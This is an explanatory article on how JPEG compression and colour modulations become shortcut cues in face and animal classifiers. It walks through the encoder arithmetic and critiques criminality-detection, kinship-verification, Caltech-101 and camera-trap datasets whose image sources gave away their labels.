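# Image compression and colour as shortcuts in face and animal classifiers

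## How compression and colour leave cues that a network can learn

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label to a picture, such as "smiling" or "neutral" for a face, or the name of a species for an animal. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks. Developers collect labelled pictures, and a training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. The procedure uses only pixels and labels, so the network can learn to rely on any property of the pixels that correlates with the label, including how heavily the file was compressed and how strong its colours are. Neither property has anything to do with smiling, but if the smiling faces in a dataset happen to be more heavily compressed than the neutral ones, a network can get most of its answers right without learning what a smile looks like.

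### When a cue becomes a shortcut

A cue is any measurable property of an image that can help predict its label. It becomes a shortcut when a model relies on it even though it is not part of what the label means, and the model's predictions fail when the cue no longer predicts the label. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that labels cows correctly on grassland but fails when the cow stands on a beach. Most cows in the training pictures stood on grass, so the network could label them by detecting the grass.

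In a hypothetical example, a developer wants to train a network to separate smiling faces from neutral ones. The smiling faces come from a photo-sharing site that compresses every upload heavily, and the neutral faces come from a studio's archive of lightly compressed portraits. The network can score well on this collection by detecting heavy compression. If it does, it will label a studio portrait of someone laughing as "neutral".

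The usual test of a classifier does not reveal whether it relies on such cues. Developers split their pictures at random into a training set and a test set, so any cue that accompanies a label in the first also accompanies it in the second. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. Every star was in the top right or bottom left of its picture, and every moon was in one of the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but dropped to random guessing when position no longer matched shape. The first test could not show which rule the network had learned, because at least three would have passed it: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller.

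*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) defines a correlation as spurious if it links the label to a feature that isn't relevant to the intended task. A model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. Under this definition, a cue can match the label in every training image and still be spurious. Relevance depends on the task, which matters more for colour than for compression. The orange of a fox's coat is part of what a fox looks like, so a classifier that uses it isn't taking a shortcut. An orange cast over the whole picture, including the snow and sky, comes from the camera or the editing software, so it isn't relevant to identifying the animal.

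### Damage without a shortcut, and the reverse

Compression can also hurt a classifier without involving a shortcut. In *Analyzing and Mitigating JPEG Compression Defects in Deep Learning*, Ehrlich, Davis and colleagues (2020) tested nine pretrained classifiers on compressed pictures from ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs sorted into classes. They varied the quality factor from 10 to 90. This setting runs from 1 to 100, and lower numbers mean coarser compression. Performance fell steeply at quality factors of roughly 10 to 50, which is heavy to moderate compression, because compression had removed detail that the networks needed.

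The loss of accuracy that Ehrlich and colleagues measured is degradation, because they compressed every class alike and an image's quality factor was therefore unrelated to its label (P(label | quality) = P(label)). They also found that further training on images compressed at randomly chosen qualities made up for much of the loss, though it somewhat reduced accuracy on uncompressed images. Because the qualities were chosen at random, this training did not link compression to class. If they had compressed the dogs more than the cats, the networks would have learned from the same training to use compression as a cue.

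Compression can create a shortcut without noticeably damaging the images. Ehrlich and colleagues regard images above quality 90 as nearly identical to the uncompressed originals. If all the cats in a dataset were at quality 98 and all the dogs at 92, viewers would not notice the difference and classifiers would lose no useful detail, but quality would predict the label perfectly. The risk of a shortcut therefore depends on whether compression differs between the classes, not on how bad the images look.

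### JPEG, step by step

JPEG has been the most popular way of compressing photographs since the early 1990s. An encoder first changes the colour coordinates. Each pixel arrives as amounts of red, green and blue from 0 to 255, and the encoder turns these into one brightness value and two colour values, by formulas that Ecma International's *JPEG File Interchange Format (JFIF)* (2009) sets out:

Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B

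Cb = −0.1687R − 0.3313G + 0.5B + 128

Cr = 0.5R − 0.4187G − 0.0813B + 128

Y is the luma, the grayscale version of the pixel. Cb and Cr measure how far the colour leans towards blue and towards red, and both equal 128 for grey. A light brown pixel with RGB values (200, 120, 80), which could belong to skin or fur, becomes Y = 139.4, Cb = 94.5 and Cr = 171.3.

The next step is chroma subsampling, which stores the two colour values at lower resolution than the luma because people see fine detail better in brightness than in colour. In the common 4:2:0 mode, each 2 × 2 block of pixels keeps its four luma values but shares one Cb and one Cr value. A 16 × 16 pixel patch then needs 256 + 64 + 64 = 384 numbers instead of 768.

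The encoder cuts each of the three channels into blocks of 8 × 8 values and transforms each block separately. CCITT (1992), the standards body that issued the JPEG specification, prescribes the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the 64 values of a block as 64 coefficients. Each coefficient measures how much of one particular striped or chequered pattern the block contains. With s(y, x) for the value in row y and column x, after subtracting 128, the coefficient for vertical frequency v and horizontal frequency u is

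S(v, u) = ¼ · C(u) · C(v) · Σ s(y, x) · cos[(2x + 1)uπ/16] · cos[(2y + 1)vπ/16]

where the sum runs over all 64 positions, and C is 1/√2 at frequency zero and 1 elsewhere. The coefficient S(0, 0) gives the average brightness of the block. High values of u and v stand for fine detail such as hair, whiskers and skin texture.

Up to this point, the encoder has lost information only through shared colour values and some small rounding. The large loss comes from the next step, quantisation. A quantisation table holds one step size, Q, for each of the 64 coefficients. The encoder divides each coefficient, S, by its step size and rounds the result to a whole number. In the notation of ISO/IEC (1993), which published the same standard, the stored value is Sq = round(S/Q) and the decoder rebuilds the coefficient as R = Sq × Q. After quantisation, the encoder packs the whole numbers into the file without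 further loss.

The standard specifies no default quantisation tables, and as Ehrlich and colleagues point out, the quality factor is not part of it either. The scale is a convention of encoding software. The version most people mean comes from the Independent JPEG Group, whose code is open to inspection in Debian's *jcparam.c*. It starts from a base table T and scales it by a percentage S (a different quantity from the coefficients above), which depends on the quality factor q:

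S = 5000/q for q below 50, and S = 200 − 2q otherwise

step = floor((S·T + 50)/100), but never less than 1

At quality 50 the scaling percentage is 100, so the encoder uses the base table unchanged. The encoder defaults to quality 75 and 4:2:0 subsampling.

The luma coefficient with horizontal frequency 4 and vertical frequency 0 represents vertical stripes that repeat every four pixels, and its base entry is 24. If its value in a block is 26, the pixels lie about three grey levels above or below the block's average, a difference that faint fur or a few eyelashes might produce.

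| Quality factor | Scaling S | Step | 26 ÷ step | Stored | Decoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 10 | 2 | 13 | 13 | 26 |
| 75 | 50 | 12 | 2.17 | 2 | 24 |
| 50 | 100 | 24 | 1.08 | 1 | 24 |
| 20 | 250 | 60 | 0.43 | 0 | 0 |

The stripes remain intact at quality 95 but are gone at quality 20. Finer patterns disappear sooner as quality drops, because the entries in the base table grow with frequency. The entry for the finest pattern is 99, which gives a step of 248 at quality 20. A coefficient then needs a magnitude of 124 to avoid being rounded to zero, compared with 5 at quality 95. Colour detail is lost even more easily, because 51 of the 64 entries in the base table for Cb and Cr are 99.

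### What stays in the decoded pixels

A decoder runs these steps backwards but cannot undo the rounding, so the picture it produces carries traces of the settings used. Three of these traces follow directly from the arithmetic.

The encoder rounds each block independently, so brightness and colour do not quite match at the block borders, leaving a faint grid with a period of eight pixels. With 4:2:0 subsampling, the grid in the colour channels has a period of sixteen pixels. High-frequency detail is weakened or lost, which makes smooth areas smoother than a camera would record them.

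The histogram of coefficients is less visible to a person but more precise. Because R = Sq × Q, every rebuilt coefficient is a multiple of its step. If we apply the cosine transform to the decoded picture on the same grid and plot all the values of our example coefficient, they cluster at 0, ±60, ±120 and so on for the quality-20 file, with gaps between the clusters, and at the even numbers for the quality-95 file. The decoder rounds pixels to whole grey levels, which spreads each cluster by a few tenths of a unit. That is far too little to close a gap of 60, and even a gap of 2 remains recognisable.

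Saving the picture again as a PNG does not remove the grid, restore the missing detail or fill the gaps, because PNG is lossless and stores the pixels exactly as they are. It does discard the JPEG header. A JPEG file in the interchange format that CCITT defines must contain its own quantisation tables, so anyone with the original can read the step sizes directly. A folder containing only PNGs may therefore look uniform and still hold two classes with different compression histories, without the headers that would be the easiest evidence of the difference.

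Resizing alters the traces. Shrinking a picture from 500 pixels across to 256 reduces the grid's period from 8 pixels to about 4.1 and blurs the peaks in the histogram. The difference in fine detail may also weaken, but it will not necessarily disappear.

### Colour changes as formulas

A colour modulation is a change applied to the colours of a whole image. The simplest is conversion to grayscale, which replaces all three channels of a pixel by the luma

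g = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B

Software differs slightly in the weights (PyTorch's image library has 0.2989 for red), and the difference is too small to matter here.

Saturation scaling moves each channel x towards or away from that grey value:

x' = g + s(x − g)

With s = 1 the pixel is unchanged, with s = 0 it turns grey, and with s above 1 its colour grows stronger. For the brown pixel (200, 120, 80), g is 139.4. At s = 0.5 the red channel becomes 139.4 + 0.5 × 60.6 = 169.7, and the whole pixel becomes about (170, 130, 110), a duller brown of the same brightness. The brightness stays the same because the three weights sum to 1, which keeps the luma at g. Two pictures that differ only by this operation therefore have the same grayscale version, up to rounding and clipping. Clipping happens when a channel leaves the valid range. At s = 2, for example, the red channel would reach 261, so software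 reduces it to 255. Kornia, a library for image processing, writes the operation as (1 − s)·grey + s·image, which is the same formula rearranged, and then clips the result.

"Saturation" can also refer to a different operation, so anyone reading about an experiment should check which one it used. Kornia's documentation lists both: blending with the gray image, as above, and scaling the saturation in the HSV colour model, which keeps a pixel's largest channel (its "value") fixed. Halving the brown pixel's saturation in HSV gives (200, 160, 140) and raises its luma from 139 to 170. An experimenter who plants a "saturation" cue this way also plants a brightness cue, which remains after conversion to grayscale.

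Hue rotation changes which colour a pixel has. Let a = Cb − 128 and b = Cr − 128. These are coordinates in a plane with grey at the centre, where distance from the centre is the strength of the colour and direction is the hue. Rotation by an angle θ leaves Y alone and sets

a' = a·cos θ − b·sin θ

b' = a·sin θ + b·cos θ

after which the inverse of the conversion formulas gives red, green and blue again. The brown pixel has a = −33.5 and b = 43.3. A quarter turn makes it (92, 178, 63), a green, and a half turn makes it (79, 159, 199), a light blue. In both cases the luma is still 139.

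Implementations of hue rotation also vary. The matrix in Rogue Wave Software's *The IlvColorMatrixFilter Class* (2018) uses luma weights of 0.213, 0.715 and 0.072, so it preserves a somewhat different grey value. The code in Gemfury's *functional tensor*, a copy of a module from PyTorch's image library, shifts the hue coordinate in HSV instead. A third of a turn in HSV swaps the channels, so the brown pixel becomes (80, 200, 120) or (120, 80, 200), depending on the direction, with a luma of 155 or 106. Clipping can change the luma even when the rotation is correct. Lilley, writing on a mailing list of the web standards body W3C, judged the web's built-in hue rotation misleading for this reason. Pure blue, (0, 0, 255), has a luma of 29. Half a turn would put its blue channel at −197, and clipping that to zero gives a dark yellow of (58, 58, 0) with a luma of 51.

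The remaining modulation, brightness change, usually multiplies all three channels by the same factor. A factor of 0.8 changes the brown pixel to (160, 96, 64), with luma 111.

### Why training picks up these cues

An image is aligned if its cue matches the usual pairing of cue and label in the training set, and conflicting if its cue contradicts that pairing. The alignment rate is the share of training images that are aligned. If the invented smile dataset has 500 smiling faces, 475 heavily compressed and 25 lightly, and 500 neutral faces, 25 heavily compressed and 475 lightly, then 950 images are aligned, 50 are conflicting, and the alignment rate is 95 per cent.

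Training lowers the loss, most often the cross-entropy, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. With two labels, a network that has learned nothing assigns 0.5 to each and has a loss of ln 2, or 0.693. If the network then learns only a compression cue that is right for 95 per cent of images, and answers with 95 per cent confidence, its loss falls to 0.95 × 0.051 + 0.05 × 2.996 = 0.199. This removes about 71 per cent of the loss without the network using the mouth or any other facial feature.

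A worse effect of the compression cue is that it slows the rest of the training. For each image, training pushes the network's output in proportion to the gap between the predicted probability and the true label. At the start that gap is 0.5 for every image. Once the network has learned the compression cue, the gap is 0.05 on aligned images and 0.95 on conflicting ones, which averages 0.095 across the training set. A smile detector that is just starting to form therefore gets about a fifth of the push it would have had without the cue. At an alignment rate of 100 per cent, the push shrinks towards zero as the network's confidence grows.

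This arithmetic assumes that the network learns the cue before it learns to recognise a smile. This order is likely, partly because a smile occupies a small part of the picture, while compression and saturation affect all of it. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size, holds 784 JPEG blocks, each containing the cue, and most of them remain when the picture is cropped or the mouth is covered. The cue also takes less processing to detect. Recognising a smile takes several stages because faces differ in pose, lighting and shape. Filters that subtract neighbouring pixels can measure fine detail, and filters that subtract one colour channel from another can measure colour strength, so the network only has to average either result over the picture.

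The first explanation in Steinmann and colleagues' survey of the literature is simplicity bias, which means that a network tends to learn a spurious feature when it is easier to learn than the relevant one. Models also tend to rely on a spurious feature when it is less noisy than the relevant ones. Compression fits this description well, because software applies the same table to every file, whereas smiles vary. Very large networks can also memorise the few training images that lack the shortcut, here the 50 conflicting ones, and so bring the loss close to zero without learning the intended feature. Simplicity cannot be the whole explanation, because Steinmann and colleagues also cite work in which models learned a spurious correlation that was no easier to learn.

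Geirhos and colleagues note that discriminative training, which only has to tell classes apart, uses any feature sufficient to do so on the given data and requires no model of what a realistic example looks like. They also note that networks pick up high-frequency patterns almost invisible to people, so a network can learn a compression difference that nobody can see. A network's design can prevent it from learning some shortcuts. Their star-and-moon network was fully connected, with separate weights for every position, and they observe that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, could not have learned to rely on position. But the convolutional design helps a network learn compression and colour cues, because applying identical filters and then averaging the results is well suited to detecting a cue that runs across the whole picture.

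All this makes the shortcut likely, but a particular network may not have learned it. Resizing may have blurred the cue, or the alignment rate may be too low for the cue to be useful.

### Where the difference between classes comes from

Steinmann and colleagues divide spurious correlations by origin. Some exist in the world, where waterbirds are on water more often than landbirds. Others come from how people gathered the data, as in a dataset where every waterbird picture carries a photographer's signature and no landbird picture does. Compression and colour cues belong mostly to the second group, usually because someone collected different classes from different sources. Each source has its own cameras, editing habits and export settings, which affect every picture of its class. For example, a dataset made to tell criminals from other people by their faces drew its two classes from separate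 sources. Colour could be a similar cue in an animal dataset. Almost all photographs of the thylacine, extinct since the 1930s, are black and white, so a classifier trained to tell it from modern dogs could rely on the lack of colour.

The sources need not correspond exactly to the classes. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan. Every hospital contributed both sick and healthy patients, but pneumonia was far more common at some than at others, so the network could make a reasonably good guess from the hospital alone.

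Large image collections from the web can have the same fault, and researchers have measured an association of this kind even in ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues stress that a larger dataset does not fix the problem. If the smiling faces come from one site and the neutral ones from another, ten times as many pictures from the same two sites will have the same alignment rate, and the network will have ten times as many examples from which to learn the shortcut.

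## Face and animal datasets whose image source gave away the label

The first step in checking a dataset for this fault is to find out where the pictures in each class came from. A spreadsheet is enough, with a row for each source, a column for each label, and the number of pictures in each cell. Knowing the source does not help predict the label if every source supplied the classes in the same proportions. But if a source appears under only one label, any trace it leaves in its pictures reveals that label.

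### Criminality from faces

Hashemi and Hall (2020), in *Criminal tendency detection from facial images and the gender bias effect*, reported that a convolutional network could distinguish the faces of criminals from those of non-criminals with 97 per cent accuracy on test pictures. Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020), in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, re-examined how Hashemi and Hall had collected their pictures.

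| Source | Labelled criminal | Labelled non-criminal |
|---|---|---|
| NIST mugshot database | 5,000 | 0 |
| Five other face datasets | 0 | 5,000 |

The criminal faces came from 8,401 grayscale mugshots that NIST, the American standards agency, distributes to researchers. The other faces came from 39,713 colour pictures in five research collections. Hashemi and Hall cropped the mugshots to the face, converted the colour pictures to grayscale, kept 5,000 frontal views for each label and resized everything to 128 × 128 pixels. After these steps the two classes looked comparable, partly because nearly all the faces had neutral expressions.

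Bowyer and colleagues point out that four differences still matched the label in every picture. First, the mugshots and the non-criminal pictures came from different sources. Second, the mugshots were prints that NIST had digitised with one camera model, a Kodak MegaPixel1, while the non-criminals had been photographed in person with various cameras. Third, the mugshots were lossless PNG files and the other pictures were JPEGs. Fourth, the mugshots had been grayscale from the start, whereas Hashemi and Hall had converted the others with their own software. Converting a JPEG to grayscale does not remove its compression traces, because the encoder rounds the luma as well as the colour values.

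The published numbers show that image size and gender were also cues to the label. The cropped mugshots ranged from 238 to 813 pixels across and the other faces from 87 to 799. Any face under 128 pixels had to be enlarged, which made it less sharp, and all of these faces were non-criminals. There were 4,796 men among the 5,000 criminals and 3,727 among the 5,000 non-criminals. Labelling every man a criminal and every woman a non-criminal would therefore be right for 4,796 + 1,273 = 6,069 of the 10,000 pictures, or 61 per cent. Hashemi and Hall also ran their networks on men alone, which removes the gender cue but not the differences in source.

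Hashemi and Hall knew that the two classes came from different sources, and wrote that differences in camera, lighting and resolution might have "slightly contributed" to the result. They could not determine from their data how much. A network that recognises criminal faces and one that recognises NIST's mugshots would give the same answer for every picture in the collection, so accuracy on that collection cannot distinguish between the two explanations. In the terms used for the smile dataset, the alignment rate is 100 per cent and there are no conflicting images.

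The critique proves no more than this about the 97 per cent. It does not identify the trace that the network used, and compression is only one of several candidates. Bowyer and colleagues nevertheless consider it "infinitely more likely" that the network separated the classes by differences unrelated to facial structure. One reason, separate from the image traces, is that they see no sensible way to label a face as criminal. A person's face does not change when they plan a crime, commit it or hear the verdict, so it is unclear which photographs of a future convict should count as criminal. American police take mugshots on arrest, so the mugshots do not establish guilt either.

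Bowyer and colleagues also ran an experiment to show how easily a classifier can tell such sources apart. They took 1,721 frontal faces from the NIST mugshots and 1,721 from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of photographs not taken for police purposes. They represented each face by the directions of edges in small cells of the image, and trained a support vector machine, a much simpler classifier than a neural network, on 60 per cent of the faces. It correctly classified 95.86 per cent of the rest. It also classified as criminals 63 per cent of 689 faces from FERET, a third research collection, in which the researchers expected almost nobody to have a conviction.

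The first result shows that a classifier can reach 96 per cent accuracy by learning only to tell two collections apart. It is weak evidence about compression, because edge directions also capture pose, expression and framing, which vary far more in Labeled Faces in the Wild than in mugshots. The FERET result is useful because we can interpret it without knowing which cue the classifier used. A classifier that detected criminality should not have labelled most of these people as criminals. According to Bowyer and colleagues, the papers that claim to detect criminality from faces leave out this check.

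Bowyer and colleagues suggest ways to collect photographs of criminals and non-criminals from a shared source, though they did not train a network on such data. One could use identical twins of whom only one has a criminal record, or crop a person with a record and a similar-looking person without one from the same group photograph. They also cite a Cornell study in which people judged photographs from one source. The participants did only slightly better than chance, and the study's author thought that context outside the face probably drove many of their decisions.

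The journal has since retracted the paper by Hashemi and Hall, but for a different reason. In the notice, *Retraction to: J Big Data (2020) 7:2*, they state that they had not sought their ethics committee's approval for a study using human biometric data. They do not mention the image sources, so the argument that the 97 per cent was an artefact comes from the spreadsheet, not the retraction.

#### When researchers try to scrub the source out

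Wu and Zhang (2016), in *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, defended an earlier experiment that had the same weakness but took more precautions. It used 1,856 identity photographs of Chinese men. Police departments and ministries had supplied or published the 730 photographs of criminals. Wu and Zhang had gathered the 1,126 photographs of non-criminals from the web, mostly from the sites of organisations such as law firms and estate agents. Their best network reached 89.51 per cent accuracy, compared with 61 per cent for labelling every photograph "non-criminal".

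The researchers took precautions against the traces that cameras and compression leave. All the files had a JPEG quality of 90 or higher. The researchers removed the remaining compression noise with a restoration method, kept only the luminance, and gave every picture the same distribution of grey levels. They then added random noise to mask any remaining camera traces. The network's accuracy fell to 76.88 per cent at the stronger of two noise levels.

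The added noise was strong enough to hide fine compression traces. Its standard deviation was 0.03, or about 8 grey levels if pixel values ran from 0 to 1. At quality 90, the stripe coefficient from the JPEG example has a step of 5, so this noise fills the gaps in its histogram. Accuracy fell by almost 13 points, perhaps because the network had been using such traces, or because it had been using fine facial detail that the noise also hid. The remaining accuracy cannot have come from those traces, but it could still have come from differences in lighting, sharpness or expression between photos from a company's website and those from a police file, which noise on individual pixels does not hide.

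Wu and Zhang also classified faces using only the positions of landmarks such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. Accuracy was between 79 and 84 per cent without noise, and they argue that landmark positions do not depend on the camera. This is good evidence that compression is not the whole explanation. But the positions depend on how far away the camera was and on whether the person was about to smile, and people posing for an employer's website have a reason to look pleasant. Wu and Zhang accept that they did not control for faint differences in expression or for the men's socioeconomic status.

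One of their checks could not show whether the network relied on image source. They assigned the labels at random, retrained, and got 48 per cent accuracy, which rules out a classifier that had memorised its training pictures. But randomising the labels also breaks their link to source, so accuracy would have fallen in the same way if the original network had relied on source alone.

### Kinship from faces

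In kinship verification, a program decides whether the people in two face photographs are close relatives. Two of the most widely used test collections, KinFaceW-I and KinFaceW-II, pair public figures with their parents or children. The first has 533 related pairs and the second has 1,000. Each also has an equal number of unrelated pairs, so guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy.

In the Kinship Face in the Wild data sets, the individual photograph could give away the label, which a list of source websites would not have revealed. Bordallo Lopez, Boutellaa and Hadid (2016) noted in *Comments on the “Kinship Face in the Wild” Data Sets* that most of the related pairs were two crops from one picture. The unrelated pairs combined people from different families, who seldom appear in a photograph together. Crops from the same picture share its lighting, camera and any colour cast, so a program can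 do well by checking whether the colours match.

Their method does just that and requires no training. It uses the Lab colour space, which has one axis for lightness and two for colour: a, from green to red, and b, from blue to yellow. For each crop, it averages the two colour values, and it then scores the pair by the distance between the averages. Taking the ordinary straight-line distance,

d = √[(a₁ − a₂)² + (b₁ − b₂)²]

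Suppose a mother and son stand under the same yellowish lamp, and their face crops have average colour values of (18, 30) and (16, 27). The distance between them is √(4 + 9) = 3.6. A stranger photographed outdoors might average (12, 14), which is 17.1 from the mother. A program that labels every pair with a distance below 10 as related gets both cases right without comparing facial features.

Bordallo Lopez and colleagues report that this performed about as well as the best methods of the time, and Bowyer and colleagues add that it beat several published algorithms. Bordallo Lopez and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using the two collections for kinship verification unless they have a compelling reason.

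#### A classifier that knows only about shared photographs

Two crops from the same picture share more than colour. In *From Same Photo*, Dawson, Zisserman and Nellåker (2018) tested how well a program could do on kinship tests using all of these shared cues together. They trained a network to decide whether two faces came from the same photograph, using people who were probably unrelated, and then treated its answers as judgements of kinship.

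To find unrelated people in shared photographs, they ran 125 web searches for terms such as "business meeting" and "school students". A face detector found at least two usable faces in 24,827 of the pictures, which gave 914,517 pairs. They made the negative examples by replacing one face of a pair with a face from a different photograph. The network passed both faces through a pretrained face recognition model with fixed weights and learned only how to compare the outputs. On held-out group photographs, its equal error rate was 6.97 per cent, meaning that at the threshold where the two error rates are equal, it missed about 7 per cent of the same-photo pairs and wrongly accepted about 7 per cent of the others.

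Dawson and colleagues applied this network to five kinship collections without retraining it. They used the kinship labels only to choose a threshold and, for each collection, the best-performing crop size, which may have inflated the results slightly. They also gathered other researchers' published accuracies for real kinship methods.

| Collection | Same-photo network | Median published method | Best published method |
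|---|---|---|---|
| KinFaceW-I | 76.8% | 78.8% | 96.9% |
| KinFaceW-II | 90.2% | 82.8% | 97.1% |
| Cornell KinFace | 76.7% | 79.0% | 94.4% |
| Families in the Wild | 58.6% | 68.8% | 74.9% |
| TSKinFace | 88.6% | 87.2% | 93.4% |

On KinFaceW-II, a network with no training in kinship recognition outperformed most of the methods designed for it. Human judges scored 74 per cent on the same dataset. The network did best on mothers and daughters, at 94.8 per cent, and worst on fathers and daughters, at 84.5 per cent. Dawson and colleagues think this difference more likely reflects which relatives tend to appear in photographs together than how strongly they resemble each other.

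These accuracies allow a rough estimate of how common shared photographs are. Let s be the share of related pairs that come from one picture, e the network's error rate, and A its accuracy on a collection with equal numbers of related and unrelated pairs. If no unrelated pair shares a picture, then

A = ½[s(1 − e) + (1 − s)e + (1 − e)], which gives s = (2A − 1)/(1 − 2e)

With e = 0.07, s is about 0.93 for KinFaceW-II and 0.62 for KinFaceW-I. These estimates are only rough, because they assume that the network has the same error rate on these collections as on its own test pictures. They agree with Dawson and colleagues' observation that KinFaceW-II contains more pairs taken from the same photograph.

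Dawson and colleagues conclude that existing kinship models probably explain little actual kinship. Their results make this plausible but do not prove it. They show that the cue was available and how much accuracy it could provide, but a published method that scores 83 per cent may have reached that figure using other cues. The best methods also score well above the same-photo network on every collection, and the table does not show whether they detect shared photographs better or also recognise some resemblance.

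#### Could the colour be skin colour?

Relatives tend to have similar skin, so matching colours might be legitimate evidence of kinship. Wu, Boutellaa and colleagues (2016) treat colour this way in *On the usefulness of color for kinship verification from face images*. They added colour to methods that had used only grayscale texture, and accuracy rose on two benchmark collections in all three colour spaces they tried. The three researchers who exposed the colour problem in KinFaceW also co-wrote this paper, so they did not regard colour as worthless.

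Dawson and colleagues reply that colour also reveals more about a picture's background and overall tone, which would raise accuracy on any dataset with pairs taken from the same photograph. Comparing colour with grayscale cannot decide between these explanations, because removing colour removes information about both skin tone and lighting. Deciding between them would require testing only on pairs from different photographs, whether related or unrelated. If colour still helped, lighting would no longer be the obvious reason. The program might still only be recognising shared ancestry, so the unrelated pairs would need to be matched for ancestry too.

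Ancestry also complicates the same-photo experiment. People at a business meeting or in a school class are more likely to share ancestry than two people from random photographs, so the network could have learned to use skin tone or other signs of ancestry. The result on Families in the Wild suggests that this did not contribute much, because the network reached only 58.6 per cent there, even though relatives in that collection presumably share ancestry as often as relatives in any other.

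Collectors can avoid the problem by taking each family member's face from a different photograph, as at least two kinship collections do. Separate photographs of each member are hard to find for ordinary families, so these collections over-represent celebrities, which introduces another bias. Dawson and colleagues suggest running a same-photo classifier while assembling a collection, and either removing the pairs it detects or making same-photo pairs equally common among related and unrelated people.

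### A dark border on leopard pictures

Tongloy and Jomtarak (2026), in *Seeing Why*, came across a fault that, unlike those above, is not visible in a description of how the data were collected. They used the ten largest object classes of Caltech-101, an established collection of photographs, with the images reduced to 32 × 32 pixels. The classes include leopards, hawksbill turtles, aeroplanes and watches. They simulated two classifiers on an ordinary computer, a quantum circuit and an optical device, both designed so that the evidence for a class divides exactly into contributions from different parts of the encoded picture.

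The maps of this evidence showed that the quantum circuit recognised leopards by the top edge of the picture. The leopard photographs had a dark frame. In the test pictures, their top row had an average brightness of 50, compared with 88 in the row below and 150 in the top row of other classes. A two-pixel-wide ring around the edge covers 23 per cent of the picture, but in a typical leopard picture it held 89 per cent of the net evidence.

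Tongloy and Jomtarak then painted over the ring with each picture's own average colour. Accuracy dropped to 10 per cent on leopards and from 62 to 47 per cent over all ten classes. The test set has 300 pictures, including 30 leopards, so the overall drop represents about 45 correct answers. Leopards can account for at most 27 of these, because the classifier still got 3 of the 30 right, so at least 18 or so must come from other classes. Some of those classes may also have had useful evidence at the edge, as hawksbill turtles did in the training pictures, or the painted ring may have been unlike anything the classifier had seen. Blanking a region therefore overstates the effect of a shortcut if the region matters for other reasons. The case for leopards is much stronger with the evidence maps and brightness figures than it would be with the blanking alone.

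To remove the frame, they trimmed 4 per cent from every side and retrained, this time adding random crops. The median share of leopard evidence in the ring fell from 0.89 to 0.17, which is less than the ring's share of the area, and the evidence moved to the animal's body and legs. A single run of a circuit of this type on the trimmed pictures reached 63.7 per cent accuracy. With 300 test pictures, the uncertainty is about 5.5 points either way, so this is not an improvement over 62 per cent, but it suggests that the classifier does not need the frame to reach similar accuracy.

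Tongloy and Jomtarak discovered the frame on test pictures, chose the trim to fit it, and reported results on the same pictures, so they describe those results as exploratory. The leopards in the 2,644 training pictures also have the frame, so its presence is not in doubt. They do not trace where it came from. One supplier or one scanning session could explain it, but a spreadsheet with a single row for "Caltech-101" would not show either. They also note that the motorbikes are on white studio backgrounds and the ketches, a type of sailing boat, are on water, and trimming the edges removes neither background.

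### Camera traps and medical photographs

Wildlife researchers often use camera traps, which take a picture when an animal moves in front of them. Many of these cameras record in colour by day and in infrared at night, which produces grayscale pictures. Species differ in when they are active, so a classifier can use grayscale as a cue to the species even if every picture comes from the same camera.

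Suppose a collection has 1,000 photos of badgers, 900 of them taken at night in grayscale, and 1,000 photos of squirrels, 980 of them taken by day in colour. A program that labels every grayscale photo "badger" and every colour photo "squirrel" gets 1,880 of the 2,000 right, or 94 per cent. But it mislabels every badger photographed by day, and a researcher who wants to know whether badgers are changing their habits needs those photos.

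Unlike in the criminality case, the correlation here is real, because badgers are nocturnal. The cue will keep working as long as the cameras and the animals' habits stay the same. It fails when someone installs cameras with a white flash, which record colour at night, or applies the classifier to visitors' photographs. Converting all the pictures to grayscale would not fully remove the cue, because fur reflects infrared differently from visible light and a flash leaves the background dark. A better first step is to count the colour and grayscale pictures of each species, which is easy because the three channels of a grayscale pixel are equal. The classifier's accuracy on daytime badgers and night-time squirrels then shows how much it depends on the cue.

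Medical datasets can have the same flaw as the mugshot study. If a clinic photographs patients with a genetic condition and the developers download healthy faces from the web, the source matches the label in every picture. Bowyer and colleagues accept that software can detect certain health conditions from a face with reasonable accuracy, so a classifier trained on such a dataset may have learned something about both the condition and the clinic's camera, and high accuracy wouldn't show how much it relied on each. Healthy siblings photographed in the same room on the same day as the patients would be far better controls.

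### Questions to ask of any collection

Bowyer and colleagues propose that reviewers reject any paper that claims to predict a label from images if each label's images come entirely from a different source. This rule would have excluded the mugshot study, and it would also exclude a study that compares photographs from one archive with generated images from another. It would not exclude the study of hospital scans, in which pneumonia was merely more common at some hospitals, or the leopard study. The spreadsheet therefore needs to show the proportion of each label in each source, as well as which labels are absent, and to divide sources more finely than by dataset name.

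Most of the information about a collection's images is in the paper that introduced it, the manuals of any older datasets it drew on, and the original files. These records can conflict. Hashemi and Hall reported 8,401 mugshots, but Bowyer and colleagues identified the source as a NIST database whose page lists 3,248, and could not explain the difference.

- Which website, archive, clinic or camera supplied each picture, and in what proportions did it supply each label?
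- What format, size and colour mode did the pictures have before anyone converted them?
- Did every class go through the same cropping, conversion and resizing, in the same software?
- How did the collectors choose the comparison class, such as the non-criminals, the unrelated pairs or the healthy controls?
- Do several pictures, or both halves of a pair, come from one photograph or one session?
- Did anyone assign the label by looking at the source, as with a mugshot that counts as proof of crime?
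- For animals, at what time of day and under what lighting did the cameras record each species?
- Is there a source that contains every class and that nobody used for training, so that it can serve as a test?

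## Real and generated images: detectors that learned the file format

A detector of AI-generated images is a classifier with two labels, "real" and "generated". Its developers usually download the real pictures, which are nearly always JPEGs, then generate the others themselves and save them as lossless PNGs. The pictures' compression then matches their labels, and a detector that relies on compression will fail on generated pictures saved as JPEGs.

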